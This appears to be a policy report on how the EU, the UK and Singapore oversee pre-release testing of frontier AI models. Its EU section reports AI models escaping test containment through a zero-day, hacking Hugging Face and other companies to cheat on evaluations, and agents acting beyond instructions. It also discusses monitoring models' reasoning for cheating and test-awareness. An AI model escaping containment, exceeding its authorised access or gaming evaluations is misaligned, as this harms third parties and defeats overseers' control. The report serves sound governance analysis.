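The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including AI used by the police and border agencies.

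For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes further draft rules that appear to concern these systems. They would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years.

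The Omnibus doesn't let the AI Office search a company's premises over its duties as a model provider. But many leading developers sell chatbots built on their own models, so the same company can be subject to both sets of powers. The AI Office may use information from an inspection for the purposes of the AI Act, which seem to include enforcing the testing duty. If it inspected a chatbot and found evidence that the developer had skipped safety tests on the underlying model, it could probably follow this up under Article 91. An inspection launched mainly to find such evidence would be open to challenge. It would also be limited to premises in the EU, and a US developer may keep the relevant staff and computers elsewhere.

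## EU enforcement since August 2026

In the four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission used only the mildest of them against model providers, the request for information. As of 6 December 2026, it had announced no model evaluations, interim measures, formal proceedings or fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January.

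Before August, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. In May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn about Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, and to request access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported.

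### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the Commission's later activity followed from an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, escaped from the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a *zero-day*, a flaw that a software maker doesn't yet know about, in another company's product. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported that OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

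On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies, also during cybersecurity tests.

These cases show a risk in pre-release testing. To elicit a model's capabilities, developers usually give it working hacking tools and remove its refusals. If the test environment then fails to contain the model, it can reach the open internet with those tools and without those refusals. Developers therefore need stronger containment as they improve elicitation.

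The Commission heard about both cases before the public did. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quoted an official who said on 31 July that the two companies had informed the Commission privately and would send more information. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in was "silence". The Alliance made this complaint before 2 August, when the Commission could first use its formal powers.

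### What companies must report, and when

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accepted the specific deadlines in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
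| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

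If OpenAI had realised on Monday 13 July that its models were inside Hugging Face's systems, its first report would have been due by Saturday 18 July. OpenAI filed a formal report on the break-in, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The company told the Commission before it told the public, but that doesn't prove it met the five-day deadline.

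Reporting has been patchier for other incidents. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

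Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, told reporters in early September that "we have indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Ten days after that article, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. OpenAI may have described the incident to the AI Office without filing a report under Article 55, but neither article says so.

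Part of the problem is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is based on harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment and doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in that damaged nothing isn't a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the duty might not cover future incidents. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was reading the duty narrowly.

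The reporting deadline also doesn't cover incidents a company fails to notice, because it starts only when the company becomes aware of them. If OpenAI didn't know in May what its agents were doing at RubyGems, the five days had not begun. In such cases, the AI Office depends on the company's monitoring or on outsiders who happen to find the traces. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster, which should help with delays but not with undetected incidents.

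### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, including the duty to test.

The Commission didn't publish a list of the companies that received its information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the total at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, and some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security. The Commission therefore probably didn't ask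 most of the companies about dangerous capabilities.

Virkkunen didn't name any of these developers. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no letter in August might already have satisfied the AI Office, or might not have come to its attention. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received one.

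The safety questions that Virkkunen described covered:

- how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The question about evaluators is the most relevant to pre-release testing. Evaluators may be reluctant to complain about a client that gives them less access than the Code requires. A formal request lets the AI Office compare companies' answers with the evaluators' accounts. Virkkunen's description doesn't mention the results of companies' internal tests, though the Article 55 questions may have covered them.

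According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer. Article 101 doesn't require the second request. It seems to be a courtesy, and it fits the "constructive dialogue" that a Commission official promised in an interview with Soares.

### From requests to a possible investigation

The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents came to light. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

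By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. That finding is the clearest sign so far that the AI Office checks what companies send it. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and partly concerned whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

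In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had pressed both companies for more detail. It wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

The last question matters for testing as well as for incidents. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to check whether the model is cheating or has noticed that it is being tested. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a good test score will be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

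It isn't clear whether these questions were a new formal request or a follow-up to October's. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies, according to Stanciuc.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Commission would have a difficult case against either company because both sets of incidents happened during testing, and the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argued in October that this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment.

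According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking offered Bloomberg a different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The theory has some basis in the text, because Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development. It is stronger for a model already on the EU market, because the provider must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is available. If Sol was on the market in July, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the Act didn't apply to Sol at all, but it could still argue that this particular use was research. OpenAI could make both arguments about a model it had never released.

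Timing is also a problem because the Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission could fine model providers. OpenAI could object that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid this objection by basing its case on a failure that continued into August, for example if OpenAI kept using a risk assessment that the incident had shown to be inadequate. The questions about what the companies have changed since the summer would help build such a case.

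The exclusion would make little sense if it covered every escape, because a test environment is meant to keep a dangerous model away from other people's computers. Once the model has broken into another company's live systems, the harm is the same as if a released model had done it. But courts interpret the Act's words as well as its purpose, so the Commission could lose a first case on these facts. Investigating weak evaluations of a released model would carry less legal risk but attract less attention.

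### The people who do the work

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people, regulation and compliance had 34, and the whole AI Office had 145. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. The differences are small enough that new hires or different ways of counting could explain them.

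Soares reported that the Commission has proposed hiring another 38 people for enforcement, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. However, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people who would start monitoring companies, as if they were already in place.

In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the full team that implements the Act. The safety unit would have 76 people even if it got all 38 proposed posts. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 by 2030.

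The chairs cared as much about who the Commission hires as about how many, and wanted it to recruit faster, pay technical experts more and approach them directly, as UK AISI does. They also worried that AI Office staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier, and proposed a separate foresight unit. If the office falls behind the technology, it may not know what to ask in a request for information, or recognise a weak answer.

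The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. It can also call on the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). In 2025, the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing systemic risks, including tests for the Code's four compulsory risks. Contractors can build and run tests, but the Office still needs permanent staff to decide what to test, judge whether the results show a breach and defend that judgement against a company's lawyers.

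Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, argued in an interview with Soares that, because only about 35 people work on enforcement, the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with that advice, but the Commission's letters to more than 30 companies about copyright, sent in the same week as its first safety questions, are less so.

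### How the Digital Services Act began

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest comparison. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest online platforms, most of them American. The law began to apply to the first group in late August 2023.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | After 48 days, to X | After 22 days |
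| First formal proceedings | After 115 days, against X | None after 126 days |
| First fine | After about 27 months, €120 million for X | None |

On this measure, the AI Office started faster than DSA enforcement did and then fell slightly behind. If it opens proceedings in December or January, its pace will be close to that of the DSA.

The same comparison suggests that a fine is a long way off. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. An AI Act case that began in January 2027 and took equally long would end around December 2028. By then, the model under investigation would probably be obsolete, and its developer would have released many others.

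A settlement can be much quicker. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the reward programme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding 105 days after opening the proceedings. The AI Act also allows binding commitments, so OpenAI or Anthropic might agree to stricter containment of their tests long before any fine.

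But the AI Office's cases could be slower than DSA cases, because it has to obtain more of its evidence from the company it is investigating. Anyone with an account can see much of what a platform does, and researchers can collect evidence for the Commission. Very few outsiders can see how a company tests an unreleased model.

### Pressure from the United States

Both companies that the Commission is preparing to investigate are American, and the US government has repeatedly attacked EU fines on American technology companies. In July, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Soares reported that President Donald Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

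These threats concerned a different law, and there is no public evidence that they have delayed the AI Office. They could still affect how willing the Commission is to move from questions to penalties. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and said the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation was one of these groups, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Proceedings in December or January would fall within that period, which ends in early February.

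The Commission is also trying to persuade the US to accept international rules. It has so far failed to persuade Trump, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. A large fine on an American developer could make those talks harder, but if the Commission never used its powers, it would have little to show other governments as a model.

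### Whether questions are enough

One of two plausible readings of the first four months is that this is how a regulator normally starts. The AI Office had to learn what companies do before it could accuse them of failings, and a rushed case could fail in court and weaken later ones. It sent its first requests within weeks, rejected incomplete voluntary answers and asked for more. Before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to start with widespread issues such as safety and security, and it has broadly done so.

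In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised an open letter to the European Council. Uuk reported that the signatories argued the latest models had changed the scale of systemic risk, because they had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some had attacked European IT systems. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Faster enforcement would not resolve their objection to self-declaration, because requests for information mostly produce a company's own records, and a regulator can't tell from those records whether they are accurate.

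The RubyGems incident supports the letter on this point, because it took outside researchers to reveal what OpenAI's agents had done. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against it, since OpenAI reported that one itself. But that attack was conspicuous, and its victim could have gone public. A company that tested a model badly would leave no such victim, so it would have much less incentive to admit what it had done.

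Verification wouldn't have to cover every model to make a difference. Suppose the AI Office chose one in ten new models at random and repeated the most important tests. If a developer misreported its results for five models, the chance that at least one of them would be checked is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

A 41% chance of discovery might deter a company that cares about its reputation, especially if discovery led to closer checks on all its models. The AI Office would probably need far fewer staff for random checks than for checking every release. It is less certain that random checks would fit Article 92, which allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, because the Commission would have to explain why choosing models at random was a proportionate way to do so. An evaluation of one model in response to a specific doubt, such as a suspiciously low hacking score, would be easier to justify.

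## Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

No UK statute in force in December 2026 requires a developer to test a frontier model before release or to hand it over for government testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote on 18 November that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which may bring some powers to inspect AI companies, isn't law yet. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office was still promising that the government would pass it (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

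Other laws can apply to AI once people use it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers data protection and discrimination law, among others, and calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". None of these laws requires a developer to check before release whether its model can, for example, break into a hospital network, so UK AISI relies on developers' agreement to test unreleased models.

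### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The arrangement goes back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for risks to national security, safety and society. Until then, developers had mostly decided for themselves who tested their models. The summit's published statement described an intention to collaborate but didn't specify which models a company had to submit, how early, or what would happen if it refused.

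British politicians soon treated the understanding as a firmer commitment. In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee described it as an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, according to WiredGov. The committee had found that some developers weren't doing so. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work, and called the refusals a breach of what the companies had agreed at the summit.

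The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that held back a model from testing, a mild sanction that would have needed no new law. The government doesn't seem to have done this regularly, since the public learned about the most important refusals of 2026 from the press. Companies made further written safety commitments at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, but those weren't legally binding either.

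### What happens in a test

UK AISI and the developer settle the terms of each test in private. The government has published some general memoranda of understanding with AI companies, such as one with OpenAI in July 2025, but these aren't legally binding. It doesn't appear to have published the agreements that govern particular tests, so most of what outsiders know comes from accounts that AISI or the developer chose to give.

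OpenAI gave one of the fuller accounts of this testing in September 2025. UK AISI had spent several months trying to defeat the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological attacks. OpenAI told the testers how the safeguards worked, showed them the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and relaxed some protections so that the testers could examine others. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing its software or retraining its filters.

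This is much deeper access than a customer gets, and it continued across more than one release. Other tests are shorter. The joint reports that UK AISI published with its US counterpart in 2024 describe testing done in a limited period with finite resources. There is no public minimum length for these tests comparable to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

The institute focuses on dangers that governments have particular reason to worry about. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they might escape human control, and how well their safeguards resist attack. Stan (2026) notes in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the institute's testers have also found AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for.

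The developer gets the results first, so it can fix problems before launch. Ministers receive advice based on the institute's work. The public sees what the institute and the company are willing to publish, often after the model's release.

Suppose the company from the hospital example gave its model to UK AISI, and the institute's testers took over the simulated network in 35% of attempts, compared with 20% in the company's own tests. The testers could tell the company how they did it, recommend a delay and warn ministers, who could call the chief executive. But if the company still preferred its own figure, it could release the model the next day without breaking any British law on pre-release testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing this kind of situation when it pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company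 safety assessments differ".

Nothing in the public record suggests that UK AISI may publish confidential findings over a developer's objection either. It could test the model as an ordinary customer after release and publish the results without needing permission. However, the model's refusals would then hide some of its abilities, and the results would come too late to influence the release.

### Results from 2024 and 2026

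UK AISI and its US counterpart published two joint evaluations in late 2024. In one, they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested its safeguards. The US testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which in most cases got past the safeguards. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October and the institutes published their findings on 19 November, so people had been using the model for four weeks before they could read the results.

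The other joint evaluation covered OpenAI's o1. The US institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. This is good evidence that o1 was somewhat better at this kind of puzzle, but not much evidence about attacks on a real company, where an intruder has to string many such steps together without being told where the weak points are.

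By April 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of that ability. The hardest exercise was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test of Claude Mythos Preview | Result |
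|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking challenges | 73% solved |
| Complete takeover of the simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Average progress through the network attack | 22 of 32 steps |
| Average progress of the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps |

No model had completed the network attack before. This one succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Even a 10% rate would be alarming for a test that takes an expert 20 hours, because an attacker can run a model many times. However, the simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

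These results show what the voluntary system can do when a developer cooperates. UK AISI had a realistic test ready and published the results within a week of the model's announcement. When Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, the institute had no pre-release results to publish because it hadn't received the model.

### Money and staff

UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. In 2025 the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. The EU's AI safety team had 38 people in the summer of 2026. By December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, or around 15 a year, though that count includes both long investigations and much quicker checks.

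The Prime Minister's Office announced another £500 million in November, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It is hard to tell how much of the new money will pay for testing, because it also has to cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute's staff may matter more than its budget. The institute has no legal powers, so a developer's main reason to cooperate is that the testers find things its own staff missed. The committee wrote that the institute's work has depended on access to talent and voluntary cooperation, and that both need protection.

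### September 2026

The UK's voluntary testing system suffered two setbacks in September 2026. On 9 September, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released the model without sending it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test a second Anthropic model and that OpenAI was expected to withhold one too.

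The White House was at least partly responsible, because sometime that month it asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had checked them. It isn't clear whether the request came early enough to explain the first omission. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described that omission simply as Anthropic declining to submit its model.

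The US government reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the Trump administration. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. On 12 October he said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

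The government says testing has continued since then. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, states that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". The answer mentions a strong relationship with Anthropic but doesn't name any models or claim that the institute gets all of the most capable ones. An outsider therefore can't tell from it whether September's gap has closed completely.

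The episode exposed a weakness in the Bletchley understanding, which didn't address the possibility that a developer's own government would ask it to refuse testing. In 2023 there was less reason to expect this than a developer refusing on its own. Britain regained access through diplomacy, but that took weeks, and in that time Anthropic released at least one of its most capable models without testing by UK AISI.

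### The bill that hasn't arrived

For more than two years, the Labour government has been promising to legislate on AI. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but it didn't include an AI bill. By early 2025 ministers had delayed publishing one, reportedly in part to avoid diverging from the new Trump administration, and that summer they were talking about a broader bill at a later date.

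The government's public position had moved away from frontier models by July 2025, when an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach can work for a hospital that buys diagnostic software, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose model that could assist a cyberattack, because no regulator supervises the criminal using it.

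The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models revived the subject. In a letter on 4 September 2026 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident he was in developers' own pre-release tests. The most formal demand for legislation came ten days later, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it.

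That bill would cover much more than frontier testing. The human rights committee is mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and access to redress, for instance when an employer's software flags workers for discipline without good reason. It wants rules for the whole supply chain and a ban on the most dangerous uses. A government could meet many of those demands without giving UK AISI a right to see an unreleased model.

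In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the questions it might put to the companies in October. One was whether they should be allowed to decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require such testing. In its November report, the committee recommended combining several kinds of legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also argued that a government that answers to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. Companies currently make those decisions about their own products.

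Ministers have avoided a clear answer. Narayan (2026) told the committee in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### The Manchester Compact

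On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, chose to start with an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Speaking to senior MPs, he proposed four principles:

- People can control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
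- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third principle is the most relevant to testing. Burnham added that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that the committee chair Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). That resembles the embedded evaluation that the EU's AI Office is considering. Burnham also offered companies independent evaluation by UK AISI and said he would make its expertise available to other countries.

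None of this creates a duty yet. The principles don't specify who would choose the experts, whether a developer could refuse them, or whether they would have to finish before a release. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these might settle some of those questions. The only bill the prime minister promised to pass in the announcement was the one on cyber security.

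Burnham acted after the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in a letter dated 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors acknowledged that this was uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems. The directors' job is to test those methods, so their doubts are a reason not to read too much into a model passing their tests.

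An exchange of letters a few days later showed that the principle of independent checking is still far from fully applied. Anthropic had let METR, the non-profit evaluator, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as developers had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published report had redactions, and Byrne asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf because the missing passages could help competitors, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking to see the full report in confidence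 by 11 December.

### Would a law secure more access?

The government's main argument against compulsory testing, made by the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, is that Britain could lose access to the newest models. According to Business Quarter, he pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. The committee that wants legislation agrees that most of the leading models come from companies in those two countries, outside British jurisdiction, and notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish weights that anybody can download.

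A developer that disliked a British law could release its model everywhere else first. How likely this is depends on what the law requires. A long approval process might well lead some companies to delay release in Britain. A duty to give UK AISI a few weeks with the model would be a much smaller burden, since the leading American developers have already been doing roughly that. In its letter to Byrne, Anthropic mentions that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI safety legislation, so at least one developer doesn't regard every law as a reason to leave.

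A better argument for keeping testing voluntary is that companies may trust the tester more. OpenAI showed UK AISI how its safeguards worked and switched some of them off. A company would have reason to be more guarded with a tester that could use the findings to fine it, and might hand over only what the law specified. Agreements are also quicker to change than laws. When models began to act as agents, the institute and the companies could start testing them in new ways without waiting for Parliament to amend a definition. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but described its path as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

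This is a serious argument for keeping the testers separate from whoever enforces the rules. It is a weaker argument against having any rules, because Parliament could give the powers to a regulator, such as the human rights committee's single regulator, and leave UK AISI as a technical body. Companies would probably still trust UK AISI somewhat less, since they would assume that the two bodies talk to each other.

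Supporters of a law can point to September, when the institute lost access to new models even though Britain had passed no law that could have driven developers away. Both parliamentary committees want new legislation, and Onwurah has asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments are still enough. In a House of Lords debate in June, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

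A statute might not have prevented that. Parliament can't bind the White House, and Anthropic would have faced an American request that conflicted with a British duty. But a law could have made testing a condition of releasing the model in Britain. Anthropic would then have had to choose between sending Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI and keeping it off the British market until it could do so. British users might have got the model later, as Reynolds fears, but the government would have known that the institute had examined any model released there.

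Access alone wouldn't determine what happens after a bad result, so the committee rightly lists the power to stop a release as a separate gap. In the hospital example, a law that gave UK AISI access to the model but left the release decision to the company would have changed nothing. A power to stop releases would also need criteria for its use, and the committee found that Britain hasn't defined which risks are acceptable.

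In the meantime, the government could make a smaller reform by publishing, for each major release, whether UK AISI tested the model beforehand and for how long. This is close to what MPs asked for in 2024. If a company refused to submit a model, confidentiality would be a poor reason for the government not to disclose the refusal, because the company would have signed no testing agreement for that model.

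## Voluntary frameworks and test methods in Singapore

No Singapore law in force in December 2026 requires developers of general-purpose models to test them before release. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, described a mix of voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. When an MP asked in February how the government would audit AI models, the digital development ministry (MDDI) replied that testing standards were still developing and pointed to its guidelines and testing tools, but mentioned no duty to test.

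### Binding rules for particular sectors

Singapore has binding laws that cover some uses of AI. In a written answer of 7 July 2026, MDDI (2026) said, for example, that employers who use AI to help choose staff will have to follow the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and that the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt AI-enabled scams.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. MDDI said that sector guidelines like these "may not be for compliance at the outset". The authority's existing notices on technology risk do bind banks, whether or not they use AI.

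The rules on medical devices are stricter. Under the Health Products Act, a company must register most medical devices, including diagnostic software, with the Health Sciences Authority before supplying them in Singapore. The health ministry's guidelines on AI in healthcare are separate and advisory.

All these rules bind the company that uses the AI or sells the specialised product. If a start-up builds a tool for reading X-rays on top of a general-purpose model, the start-up has to register the tool. The model's developer does not have to register the model unless it sells the model for diagnosis.

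### What the guidance asks for

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, writes most of Singapore's general AI guidance. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops testing tools.

The 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI comes closest to the EU duty because it addresses model developers as well as the companies that use their models. Testing and assurance is one of its nine themes. The framework encourages third-party testing and common standards, but it doesn't set a deadline for tests or a capability level that would trigger them.

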